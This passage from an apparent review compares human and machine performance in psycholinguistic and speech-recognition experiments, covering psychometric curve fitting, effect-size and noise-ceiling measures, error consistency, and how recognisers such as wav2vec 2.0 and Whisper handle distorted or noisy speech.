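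Temperature also changes the slope, because it divides the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If a model's own probabilities follow a curve with slope b and no guesses or lapses, its answers sampled at temperature T will follow a curve with slope b/T. A slope of 1 becomes 2 at a temperature of 0.5, and at a temperature of 0 the curve is a vertical step. The threshold does not move, because the two answers are equally probable there and the logarithm of their ratio is zero. A match in slope may therefore depend on the temperature the experimenter chose, but a match in threshold does not.

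Researchers who study word prediction routinely use the linking hypothesis that a probability can be treated as a response rate. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models' probabilities with the share of people who typed each word after 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least 100 answers. As in the grammar tests, models can do better when they are scored on probabilities than on written answers. In an earlier version of the puzzle study by Rakshit and colleagues, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), Llama-2-70B gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every item.

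*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes several obstacles to reading a yes/no answer from the probabilities for the next word. "Yes" and "yes" are separate entries in a model's vocabulary, so researchers have to count both. A model may begin with "As an AI model I cannot", so its first word is neither answer. A model that writes out its reasoning first doesn't give its answer in the first word, so researchers have to let it finish and sample the results.

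Probabilities are better for finding out what a network's output contains, because they avoid the noise that comes from counting sampled answers. Sampled answers better describe how a system behaves in use, as long as the researchers report the temperature.

### When the network favours a third answer

A network's output usually covers many more possibilities than a forced choice allows, so researchers discard the others and rescale what is left:

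P("t") = p("t") / (p("t") + p("d"))

Suppose a network gives "t" a probability of 3%, "d" 1% and "p" 90%. The rescaled value for "t" is 75%, the same as for a network that gives "t" 75% and "d" 25%, so the curve would not show that the first network had classified the sound as a "p". Human data can have the same problem, since a person who hears a "p" still has to press one of two buttons. But the person knows the options before answering, while researchers rescale the network's probabilities after it has produced them. Researchers can expose the problem by reporting the total probability of the allowed answers, which is 4% for the first network and 100% for the second. Sampling has a similar problem, as Shah and colleagues point out, because a model may write an explanation instead of choosing an option.

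In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) applied the whole procedure to pictures rather than language. They generated 300 images that blended a duck and a rabbit in five proportions, using six settings of the image generator. Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and then chose "duck" or "rabbit". The researchers also gave the images to eight classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of 1,000 categories, including three kinds of rabbit and two kinds of duck. For each image, they averaged the probabilities within each animal and rescaled the two averages to add up to 1. They then drew a single answer, "duck" or "rabbit", from those probabilities.

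Each simulated participant was a set of 300 answers drawn from a classifier, and the researchers created 19 for each classifier. They fitted the same S-shaped curve to the people and the simulated participants at each setting, then compared the boundary and the slope separately. Drawing single answers gave both sets of data the same kind of counting noise, so the same fitting method suited both. However, the 19 simulated participants were repeated draws from one classifier, so they did not differ from one another as 19 people do. The rescaling also left out 995 categories, so the curves cannot show how often one of those was a classifier's first choice.

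### Spoken digits in noise

*Deep Neural Network Model of Hearing-Impaired Speech-in-Noise Perception* (Haro, Smalt and colleagues, 2020) compared people and a network on recognising spoken digits. Eight people with normal hearing listened to single digits in white noise, with 100 trials at each noise level. A simulation of the inner ear and auditory nerve turned each recording into a pattern of nerve activity, from which the network picked one of the ten digits. The researchers expressed the level of the speech relative to the noise in decibels (dB), where 0 dB means equal power and −20 dB means the noise has 100 times the power of the speech.

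People got half the digits right at −22 dB, where the noise had about 160 times the power of the speech. The network reached 50% at −20.7 dB, or about 120 times. Between −30 and 0 dB, its accuracy differed from the human average by a mean of 7.3 percentage points. The curve for people ran from 10% to 100%, and the network's ran from 9% to 97%. The network was less accurate than people mainly when the noise was weaker, which the 1.3 dB difference at the 50% point would not have shown.

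The network picked one digit for each recording, so its accuracy at each noise level was the share of recordings it got right. Its curve could be gradual without any random answers, because some recordings are harder than others.

The shared S shape is weak evidence of a match, because any system that guesses in overwhelming noise and succeeds in faint noise must climb from one to the other. The position of the curve is more informative, and the network's was close to the human one. But the network had trained on tens of thousands of noisy digits covering the same range of noise, while the people had no comparable practice. Haro and colleagues trained it on the correct digits rather than on people's answers, and did not force its results into an S shape. But they used the human curve as the benchmark when optimising the network, so the close threshold was partly a result they had aimed for.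 The network and the people also often confused two and three, and item-level scores can measure such shared confusions more precisely.

A close result with digits does not extend to speech in general. In *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021) tested several recognisers on a range of standard listening experiments and found some agreement with people in certain tests but marked differences in others. More recent systems do fairly well on noise alone, and Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* describes them as anywhere from normal to mildly impaired relative to human listeners.

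### Results that do not make an S

An S-shaped curve can only rise or only fall. Zhang's analysis gives one reason to expect this shape when the better answer changes just once along the range, as it does between "d" and "t". In many speech experiments, the answer doesn't change this way. For example, people understand speech best at its normal speed and make more errors as researchers compress or stretch it, so their errors follow a U-shaped curve. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, found the same shape in speech recognisers. Compression impaired recognition more than stretching did for both people and recognisers.

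Suppose the error rates at five speeds are 90%, 50%, 20%, 50% and 90%. With g and l fixed at 0, the best-fitting S-shaped curve is a flat line at 60%, which has no meaningful threshold. Error rates of 30%, 70%, 100%, 70% and 30% give the same line, although they peak at the middle speed instead of dipping there.

Fitting software may return a threshold even when the curve fits badly, so researchers have to check the fit. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the rate at which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, detected text that people had disguised in seven ways. Six of the curves had R² values of at least 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. The seventh had an R² of −0.24, so a flat line at the average would have fitted better, but the software still returned a threshold of 6.0.

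If responses peak in the middle, a bell-shaped curve may work. *The Whole Warps the Parts* (2026), a study of how people read visualizations, used a bell-shaped curve for judgements of whether an item was present and an S-shaped curve for judgements of whether it was larger. The study analysed the two tasks separately because a bell-shaped curve's peak and an S-shaped curve's threshold are different quantities.

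A flexible regression is more general. The simplest kind adds a squared term:

log(P / (1 − P)) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x²

The curve is U-shaped when c₂ is positive and an upside-down U when c₂ is negative, so researchers can test whether people and the network have similar values of c₂. Splines, which join several short curves smoothly, can also follow lopsided shapes. But with only five stimulus levels, a very flexible curve can pass through every point, including those that are off by chance, so researchers need more levels or a limit on how much the curve can bend.

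Instead of fitting curves, Adolfi and colleagues identified the typical human pattern for each kind of distortion and looked for it by eye in the networks' results, over a wider range of settings than the original experiments had used. This can reveal a human-like pattern that appears at a slightly different setting. It also showed that the networks' performance, unlike people's, does not recover when speech is "repackaged". But the method relies on the researchers' judgement, and searching many settings makes a chance resemblance more likely.

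Another option is to measure the distance between the curves. *SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022) did this for people and networks that recognised objects under time limits, and measured the steepness of each curve separately. Distance alone can favour the wrong network. Suppose the human error rates are again the invented 90%, 50%, 20%, 50% and 90%. One network has a 60% error rate at every speed, and another has a U shifted by one step, with error rates of 50%, 20%, 50%, 90% and 95%. The first network is off by an average of 24 percentage points and the second by 29, so the flat line counts as closer even though only the second network has the human U shape.

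## Measuring how close the agreement is

Researchers who report that a model matches people may mean different things. The least demanding test checks only whether an experimental change shifts the model's results and people's results in the same direction. Other tests check whether the shifts are the same size, whether the same items are hard for both, and whether both get the same items wrong. These tests run roughly from weak to strong, because a model is less likely to pass the later ones by accident. But a model can pass a strong test and still fail a weaker one. For example, it might rank sentences by difficulty just as people do but make ten times as many errors.

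### The same direction

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran twelve psycholinguistic experiments on ChatGPT and on Vicuna, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters. They preregistered all twelve, fixing the materials and analyses in advance so that they could not pick whichever analysis gave the best match. Each model answered every item 1,000 times. They counted a human effect as reproduced if a model's answers differed significantly between conditions in the same direction as people's. ChatGPT reproduced ten of the twelve effects and Vicuna seven.

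In one experiment, the models decided whether an invented word named a round or a spiky shape. ChatGPT chose "round" for 79% of the words that sound round to people and 49% of those that sound spiky. It also tended to repeat sentence structures. It used the structure of "The patient showed his hand to the nurse" 71% of the time after producing a sentence of that form, and 58% of the time after producing one like "The patient showed the nurse his hand".

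In two experiments, neither model reliably matched people. People tend to choose the shorter of two synonyms, such as "math" over "mathematics", when the context makes the meaning predictable. They also use context to work out who has the rifle in "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with the rifle". Vicuna failed to match people in three more experiments, including one with trick questions about Snoopy the "black and white cat", where people often overlook that Snoopy is a dog.

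The totals of ten and seven give equal weight to very unequal results. ChatGPT gave American words such as "apartment" 93% of the time when the researchers introduced themselves as American and 91% when they said they were British. This two-point difference counted as a success, while a six-point difference in the choice of short words (26% against 20%) counted as a failure, presumably because it varied more from item to item. The researchers did not compare either difference with the size of the effect in people. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that many of their experiments lacked human data for direct comparison, and that their choice of tasks may have favoured the models.

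A model's failure to match even the direction of a human effect can be more informative than a match. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tests only whether making one reading of an ambiguous sentence more plausible shifts people and models towards that reading. If the test is fair and a model's answers don't change, the model is not using plausibility as people do.

### The same size

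In *HLB*, Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) adapted ten of the twelve experiments for 20 models and collected new data from 1,905 people. One experiment used words with two meanings, such as "post". After reading a sentence about a post at an accountancy firm, people are more likely to associate "post" with work than with mail. In the new data, people's associations matched the primed meaning 20% of the time after a sentence with the ambiguous word and 18% after one with a synonym, such as "job". The figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 52% and 38%. The effect had the same direction in both, but it was 14 percentage points in the model and 2 in people.

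This was the most human-like Llama model on the overall score, which compares the full distributions of answers and equals 1 when they are identical. The score can be high even when the distributions differ considerably. If people choose the first of two possible answers 20% of the time and a model chooses it 52% of the time, the score is still above 0.9.

Models often exaggerate the effects found in people. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used three models to repeat 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects, but the effects were about two to three times as large as in people. Where the original studies found no effect, the models produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time.

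Some of this may come from how researchers express effects. A standardised effect size divides the difference between two conditions by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose a change to a story raises both people's and a model's ratings by half a point. If the standard deviation is 1 for people and 0.25 for the model, the standardised effect is 0.5 for people and 2 for the model. Repeated answers from one model often vary less than answers from different people, so researchers should also compare effects in their original units.

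Hou and colleagues did this in CogBattery, the set of text tests that includes digit span. They tested 54 open models with between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters. The 13 tests cover working memory, control of attention, memory for words and stories, reasoning about other people's minds, and confidence. Each model gave one answer per step at temperature zero, and they compared the results with published human data for each test.

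In the 2-back task, people see a series of letters and respond when the current letter matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a recent letter in the wrong position. Both people and models wrongly accepted lures more often than other non-matching letters, so the models reproduced the direction of the human effect. But the models wrongly accepted 32.8% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7.1% for people. They also accepted real matches only 4.8 percentage points more often than lures, compared with 36.7 points for people.

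In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word and ignore the word itself, which is harder when the two conflict, as when "red" is printed in blue. This conflict raised errors by 5.1 points in people and 37.1 points in models, which often gave the word instead of the colour. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the increase was 4.3 points larger than in people, and this difference could be due to chance. However, the excess of false alarms in the 2-back task was no smaller in these models.

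The text versions differed from the human tasks. In the 2-back task, the model wrote MATCH or NO MATCH instead of pressing a key, and it had no practice and no time limit. As in digit span, the earlier items stayed visible, along with the model's own answers. Forgetting is therefore an unlikely explanation for the false alarms, but some models may have misunderstood the instructions. In the Stroop task, a written colour label replaced the ink. People usually slow down when the word and the colour conflict, but the text version has no reaction times to compare with theirs. Hou and colleagues did not test anyone on the text versions, so the gaps reflect differences between the tasks as well as differences between models and people.

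Models and people can show an effect of similar size but differ in overall level. In another of the tests, people study a list of related words and later "recognise" a related word that was not on it. Warning them about this lowered false recognitions by 4.8 points in people and 5.3 points in models, but without a warning, people accepted 76.5% of such words and models 45.1%.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compares human effects with the range of effects across 41 models, since any one model may be unusual. In its passages, a character such as John puts a book in a box, and someone moves it to a basket, either in front of John or while he is away. People and models then complete a sentence about where John thinks the book is. Whether John saw the move significantly affected the answers of 14 of the 41 models, always in the same direction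 as people's, but it affected people's answers more than any model's.

Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks" than after "John looks for". The effect in people was within the range of sizes found in the models. They conclude that the statistics of language could account for the effect of the verb in people, but not for the full effect of what John saw. Comparing only the direction of the effects would not have revealed this difference. The conclusion about what John saw could change, because larger models did better and the largest in the main analysis had only 32 billion parameters.

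### The same ranking of items

An experiment usually contains many items in each condition, some harder than others. Researchers calculate a correlation across items to find out whether a model and people agree about which are harder. Illán Castillo and Valenzuela (2025), in *Using AI to replicate human experimental results*, ran four experiments on the emotional meaning of phrases that describe time with verbs of movement, first with people and then with a language model. They report rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.96.

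A rank correlation uses only the order of the items. If people rate three sentences 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates them 1, 2 and 7, the rank correlation is a perfect 1. A high correlation can also come entirely from the difference between conditions. If people and the model both find every sentence in one condition easier than every sentence in the other, their scores will correlate well even if they disagree completely about the order within each condition.

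Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024), in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, found a model that matched people's average responses but not their responses to individual items. They had 302 people play a game with descriptions of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. In some rounds, the player was given a word, such as "blue", and guessed which object the speaker meant. Someone who meant the circle could have said "circle", so "blue" suggests the blue square. In other rounds, the player chose the word.

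The researchers created 100 versions with different colours, shapes and textures, and took GPT-3.5's probabilities for each answer. They tried three ways of averaging the probabilities over all the versions, and one reproduced how often people chose each type of answer in both kinds of round. But the model also predicted large differences between individual versions that did not appear in the human answers.

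Noise in the human data can also cause poor agreement on individual items. In the false-belief study, the best model explained 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. But 613 people gave one answer each across 192 passages, an average of about three per passage, so much of the remaining variation may be noise that no model could predict.

### The noise ceiling

The best score any model could reach, given how inconsistent the human data are, is called the noise ceiling. To calculate it, researchers first estimate the reliability of the data, which is the correlation they would expect between the item averages from two groups of the same size. Suppose it is 0.64. This means that 64% of the variation in the measured averages reflects real differences between items and the rest is noise. A model that predicted the real differences perfectly would have a correlation with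 the measured averages of √0.64, or 0.80. If the model's actual correlation is 0.60, the corrected correlation is

0.60 / √0.64 = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

Dividing a model's correlation with human data by the square root of the data's reliability estimates the correlation the model would have with noise-free data. If the correlation is 0.6 and the reliability is 0.64, the estimate is 0.75. The model explains 36% of the total variance, which is about 56% of the 64% that could be explained. Dividing by 0.64 instead of its square root would give 0.94 and make the model look almost perfect.

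Researchers usually have only one group, so they split it at random and correlate the two halves. Each half is noisier than the whole group because it has fewer people. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects for this, so a correlation of 0.47 between the halves becomes a reliability of 0.64. Without this step, the ceiling would be 0.69 and the corrected correlation 0.88. The corrected correlation therefore depends heavily on the estimated reliability, and it can exceed 1 when the data are very noisy. Its calculation also treats the model's scores as exact, which they are not if they come from a few sampled answers.

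Noise in the human data does not explain every poor match. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared how people and four vision models categorized images. Even on images that every participant categorized the same way, the models agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, where chance agreement was 50%.

The natural standard for predictions of one person's answers is how well that person repeats them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a behavioural economics experiment in which models predicted individuals' answers 88% as well as the individuals repeated them.

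### The same errors

Error consistency measures how often two observers are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The observed agreement is the share of items that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. For two observers who are each right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 84% of the items, k = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. In a test of 100 items, each observer would make 20 errors, and they would share 12 of these instead of the 4 or so expected by chance.

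Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average k between two people was 0.331, while the k between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was only 0.068. CORnet-S, a brain-inspired network, had the best score on a benchmark of similarity to the visual system, but its k was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Its errors were therefore much more like those of an ordinary classifier than like those of people.

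Differences in accuracy limit how high k can go, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If a person is right on 95% of the items and a model on 60%, they must disagree on at least 35%, and k cannot exceed 0.15. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so their k can be higher. When the accuracies are equal, k is the share of answers that one observer would have to copy from the other, giving the rest independently, to produce that level of agreement. Klein and colleagues recommend making the task hard enough that people get only half the items right, because k then keeps this meaning whatever the model's accuracy.

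They also found that estimates of k are imprecise. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed published vision results, the gap between people and networks remained, but many differences between networks were not statistically significant.

If only one observer makes errors, k is 0, and if neither does, k is undefined. This is a problem for tests that are easy for current language models. Researchers then need harder items, and some choose sentences on which models disagree.

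The measure also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. If a listener hears "ship" as "chip" and a speech recogniser writes "sip", they count as agreeing because both are wrong. Applying the same formula to the answers themselves would capture shared confusions, like the one between two and three in the spoken-digit experiment. Even then, Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since different methods can produce the same output.

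### Averages and single participants

Averaging over people can hide how much an effect varies between them. Suppose a change to a sentence raises errors by 10 points on average. It might raise everyone's errors by 10 points, or it might raise errors by 40 points for a quarter of people and have no effect on the rest. A model with a 10-point effect matches the average in both cases, but in the second case no participant shows an effect of that size. This matters for claims about strategy because different people may use different strategies.

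Comparing a model with the average of people's scores can also make it look more human than people are. Suppose the scores of any two people correlate at 0.30 across items. One person's scores will then correlate at about 0.52 with the average of 19 others. A model's correlation with the average of all 20 could be as high as 0.95, because averaging removes most individual noise. A model that reached 0.70 would match the average better than a typical participant does, even though it failed to account for nearly half of the variation that people share.

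It therefore helps to compare the model with each participant, and the participants with one another. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, uses the average k between pairs of its ten observers as the ceiling for a model's error consistency. A model can exceed this average, so it is a benchmark rather than a strict upper limit. In the example above, a model with the shared pattern and no noise would correlate with a single person at about 0.55, compared with 0.30 between two people.

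Comparing a model with individual people also shows whether it falls within the normal human range. On seven of the 13 CogBattery tests, more than 70% of the models scored more than one human standard deviation from the human average. If human scores followed a bell curve, only about 32% of people would be that far away. But when people's scores vary widely, a model can be far from the average and still count as close by this measure.

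Averaging over models can also be misleading. On average, the CogBattery models were more confident and less accurate than people on a set of general questions, but only 21 of the 54 models showed both differences.

Shah and colleagues argue that researchers should try to explain the variation between people instead of treating it as noise. One approach is to prompt a model to answer as different kinds of people, though the results so far conflict. Another is to check whether abilities correlate in the same way across models as they do across people. Digit span and Stroop scores were almost unrelated in people, with a correlation of 0.06, but had a correlation of 0.44 across the CogBattery models. Much of this difference is probably due to model size, since larger models tend to do better on many of the tests at once.

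## Recognising distorted speech

Adolfi and colleagues tested speech recognisers with eight kinds of distorted speech, including the compressed and stretched speech that produced a human-like U-shaped curve. Their study comes closest to a full battery of listening experiments shared by people and networks. Psychologists have distorted speech since the 1950s to find out which parts of the sound listeners need. People cope with many of the distortions without practice, and the recognisers had not trained on them, so any resemblance did not come from practice with the distorted sounds.

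### Eight distortions

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, that describe the sound wave. For most of the tests, Adolfi and colleagues cut this list into short windows, changed every window in the same way and rejoined them. Some of the distortions separate the envelope, which is the slow rise and fall in loudness within a band of frequencies, from the fine structure, which is the rapid vibration underneath it.

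- Shuffling puts the numbers in each window in random order.
- Local reversal plays each window backwards but keeps the windows in their original order.
- Time warping speeds speech up or slows it down without changing its pitch.
- Mosaic speech averages the loudness over blocks of time and frequency, like a pixelated photograph.
- Chimaeras combine the envelope of speech with the fine structure of noise, or the other way round.
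- Masking covers part of the speech with noise at regular intervals.
- Silencing replaces part of the speech with silence at regular intervals.
- Repackaging speeds up the speech in each window and adds a silence after it.

Four recognisers took the tests. DeepSpeech is an LSTM, Silero is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across its whole input, and Fairseq-S2T and wav2vec 2.0 are transformers. Each got about 80% of the words right in undistorted speech. The score was the word error rate:

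WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. A recogniser can add any number of words, so the rate can exceed 100%.

Adolfi and colleagues looked for the human curves at 58 window lengths for shuffling and reversal, from an eighth of a millisecond to 1.2 seconds, and at 40 speeds for time warping, from a quarter of normal speed to four times normal. They tested no listeners themselves, and the people in the older studies heard different recordings, so comparing exact error rates would have meant little.

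### Five close matches

When speech was shuffled within short windows, the recognisers got steadily worse as the windows grew. They could no longer recognise the words at about 2 milliseconds (ms), when each window holds only 32 samples. People's performance declines about as steeply. Local reversal does much less damage because it keeps the mix of frequencies in each window. People understand speech perfectly when the reversed windows last between 5 and 50 ms, and they still catch some of it above 100 ms. The recognisers' performance closely matched this pattern.

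Both people and recognisers did better with mosaic speech than with locally reversed speech. With chimaeras, dividing the sound into more frequency bands improved recognition for both groups when the envelope carried the speech and worsened it when the fine structure did. Reversing only the envelopes also impaired recognition less than reversing the whole sound wave.

These matches are more informative than a shared S-shaped curve. The windows at which reversal starts to harm recognition are at least 25 times as long as those at which shuffling does, and a network could easily have had different limits. But Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that the curves may only show where the information in speech lies, since any good recogniser would perform worse when a distortion removes it.

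Performance curves for people and recognisers can also have the same shape but different widths. Like people, the newer recognisers get worse when speech is sped up or slowed down, but they tolerate less change. In *AIx Speed* (2024), faster playback impaired both people and a recogniser, while slower playback impaired the recogniser but barely affected people. In *ASR Systems Under Acoustic Challenges*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2024) found that Whisper models made noticeably more errors at speeds only 10% above or below normal, which people find completely intelligible.

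Some of this effect may be a reaction to unfamiliar processing of any kind. When Katkov and colleagues changed the pitch of the recordings, accuracy fell, but the size of the pitch change made little difference.

### Masking and silencing

People and recognisers agreed less on interrupted speech. When noise or silence takes up half of a recording, people do moderately badly with long interruptions. As the interruptions get shorter, people come to understand almost everything, then do their worst, and finally improve slightly. The recognisers differed from people and from one another. With masking, some got worse as the windows shrank from 1,000 to 100 ms, then improved quickly and did best at about 50 ms or less.

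Wav2vec 2.0's performance came closest to the human pattern, although its error rates still differed from people's. It was the only one of the four models trained on audio without transcripts before being trained to recognise speech, and the only one that worked directly on the sound wave. We can't tell from this comparison which of these features mattered. The early training may have helped, because it involved filling gaps in recordings, which is quite similar to coping with interruptions.

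### Repackaged speech

Suppose a window contains 250 ms of speech. Compressing it by a factor of three leaves 83 ms, and adding 167 ms of silence restores the window's original length. The listener hears short bursts of very fast speech, one every 250 ms, so the overall pace is unchanged.

Ghitza and Greenberg reported in 2009 that inserting silences into compressed speech helps people understand it, and other researchers have replicated the effect several times. According to *Beyond acoustics* (2024), compressing speech by a factor of three or more impairs comprehension, and restoring the original syllable rate seems to be the best way to recover some of it. People's errors follow a U-shaped curve, lowest when the added silence equals the time removed by compression and higher with less or more silence.

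None of the recognisers showed this U-shaped pattern. Their errors rose steadily as the silences grew, even at the point where people do best. Adolfi and colleagues varied the compression, the window length and the amount of silence, but no combination produced the human recovery. The networks fail even the weakest test of agreement, since a change that helps people made their recognition worse.

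The improvement is also harder to explain by the signal alone, because the silences contain no speech. It must depend on how people process what they hear. Adolfi and colleagues describe several explanations.

One explanation is that listeners use sudden rises in loudness to find their place in a sentence. Compression crowds these landmarks together, and the silences space them out again. Another is that the brain takes in speech in chunks of roughly a syllable, at a pace set by rhythms in its own activity. Very fast speech would then arrive faster than the brain could process it, and the silences would give it time to catch up. This would fit the finding, which *Beyond acoustics* cites, that speech becomes unintelligible above about 15 syllables per second.

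On a related account, people simultaneously analyse speech over short stretches of about 25 to 50 ms and longer ones of about 150 to 250 ms. When compression spoils the short-range detail, they can rely on the longer pattern, which the silences help to restore. This is compatible with both of the other accounts, and we can't decide between them from the experiments on recognisers.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that the recognisers lack all these mechanisms and probably need a different design rather than more training or a larger network. They suggest building in rhythms like those of the brain. They also say that dividing speech into units may be easier to compute than researchers have assumed. If so, the task may not require a network to divide speech the way people do.

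The evidence for a design problem is that four quite different networks failed in the same way. But all four had trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings in which narrators do not pause several times a second, so their training could also explain the failure. Training a network on repackaged speech would not show which explanation is right, because people can understand such speech without that training. A more useful test would be to add a rhythm to a network, train it only on ordinary speech and see whether the silences then help.

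### Standard hearing tests

Weerts and colleagues used tests from hearing research. Some cut off the loudest or quietest parts of the sound wave, and others added competing talkers or different kinds of noise. Several of the tests measure the speech reception threshold, the level of speech relative to noise at which a listener gets half the words right. The PyPI page for their software, *HumanlikeHearing*, lists the three recognisers: a version of DeepSpeech, a model that combined a neural network with an older statistical method, and wav2vec 2.0. The page recommends using sentences written for listening tests rather than audiobook recordings, because they are closer to what researchers usually play to people.

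All three recognisers used fine structure and periodicity, the regular vibration that gives a voice its pitch, differently from people. Weerts and colleagues concluded that none could yet stand in for human listeners, though the newer and more accurate systems tended to match people better.

This seems to conflict with the chimaera results, where the recognisers' use of fine structure looked human. The two studies used different tests, and Adolfi and colleagues looked only for the general shape of a curve, which is easier to match. Both studies found that wav2vec 2.0 was relatively close to people. Elbanna (2025) still cites both as evidence that speech networks often don't perform in human-like ways.

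### Vocoded speech and missing sounds

A vocoder divides speech into frequency channels and uses the envelope of each one to control the loudness of a noise or tone. Researchers use vocoded speech to imitate what people hear through a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve with a small number of electrodes. Sinha and Azadpour (2023), in *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations*, tested Whisper on vocoded speech and compared it with published human results. With 4 channels and no background noise, Whisper scored about 25% on sentences and 10% on single words. With 6 channels, it scored over 90% on sentences and 60% on single words.

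Whisper's curves had much the same shape as people's. In quiet conditions, for example, keeping envelope changes faster than 30 times a second made little difference to either people or Whisper. Sinha and Azadpour also copied the set-ups of two human studies as closely as they could, and found that Whisper did slightly worse than people when there were few channels or a lot of noise. This gap may partly reflect the test conditions. The listeners knew the speech would be distorted and could get used to it, and some received feedback, whereas Whisper started afresh with each recording.

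Whisper can fail very badly when there are few channels. In *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024), its character error rate reached almost 2, which means it added roughly as many characters as the correct transcript contains. A network that had also learned to represent the speaker's voice did much better than Whisper with 1 or 4 channels, and slightly worse with 16 or 64.

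A different kind of mismatch appears when sounds are missing. People tend to hear a word as complete when noise replaces one of its sounds, but not when silence does. This effect is called phonemic restoration. *Comparing human and automatic speech recognition in a perceptual restoration experiment* (Remes, López and Juvela, 2015) describes a related effect, in which speech with gaps becomes easier to understand when loud enough noise fills them.

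In *Under the hood*, Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2026) looked for something similar in wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v3. They used 30 words, such as "abdominal", and 30 invented ones, such as "gobflominal". They made versions of each in which they added noise to one consonant or replaced it with noise or silence. They then used probes to measure how much information each layer's activity held about how a speaker produces that consonant, such as where the tongue or lips block the air.

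Added noise disturbed this information least, silence disturbed it more, and replacing the consonant with noise disturbed it most. If the networks restored sounds as people do, noise in the gap should have helped more than silence. The probes of wav2vec 2.0 were more accurate for real words than for invented ones, though, and people also restore sounds more strongly in real words. But a probe measures the information in a network, while listeners report what they hear, so Gessinger and colleagues did not measure quite the same thing in networks and people.

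### The same accuracy with different errors

Transcripts with the same word error rate can contain different kinds of error. If the sentence is "the boat left the harbour", a listener who misses both nouns and writes "the left the" has left out two of the five words, an error rate of 40%. A recogniser that writes "the coat left the barber" has replaced two words and gets the same score.

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native speakers of British English with wav2vec 2.0 and two sizes of Whisper. They added steady noise or pub noise to sentences recorded with and without a face mask. People did better than wav2vec 2.0 and the smaller Whisper. Whisper large-v3 did better than people in every condition except pub noise, where they were about equal.

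*Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, from the University of Zurich, reports that people and models made different errors. When people could not hear everything, they tended to write fragments of the sentence, which were almost always grammatical. Wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions. Whisper tended to write complete, grammatical sentences, but it was more likely than people to fill the gaps with entirely wrong information. Whisper had also been trained on over 500 years of speech, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime.

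*Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mismatch with recordings of people speaking a second language. Of the four recognisers tested, only Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but the content of its responses differed substantially from theirs, especially when the noise was loud.

A later experiment in Arabic suggests the same thing. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Aldholmi (2026) mixed 40 sentences with the noise of passengers boarding a plane. With the loudest noise, 20 sighted listeners with normal hearing got 60% of the words right and Whisper got 55%. Across all noise levels, their accuracy did not differ significantly. But when people made mistakes, they mostly left words out, while Whisper mostly replaced words or added new ones.

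| | Left out | Replaced | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted listeners | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Whisper | 7% | 18% | 19% |

These figures are not very reliable. They should add up to the average word error rate, but they total 37% for people and 44% for Whisper, compared with averages of only about 21% and 24% across the four noise levels. The general pattern still matches the English results.

Part of the difference may come from the task rather than from hearing. A person who is unsure of a word can leave it out, perhaps because a wrong answer feels worse than a blank. A recogniser is trained to produce the most likely transcript, with no signal for when a blank would be better. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people to guess every word, or let the recogniser omit words to which it assigns a low probability. If the errors still differed, that would be stronger evidence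 that people and recognisers process speech differently.

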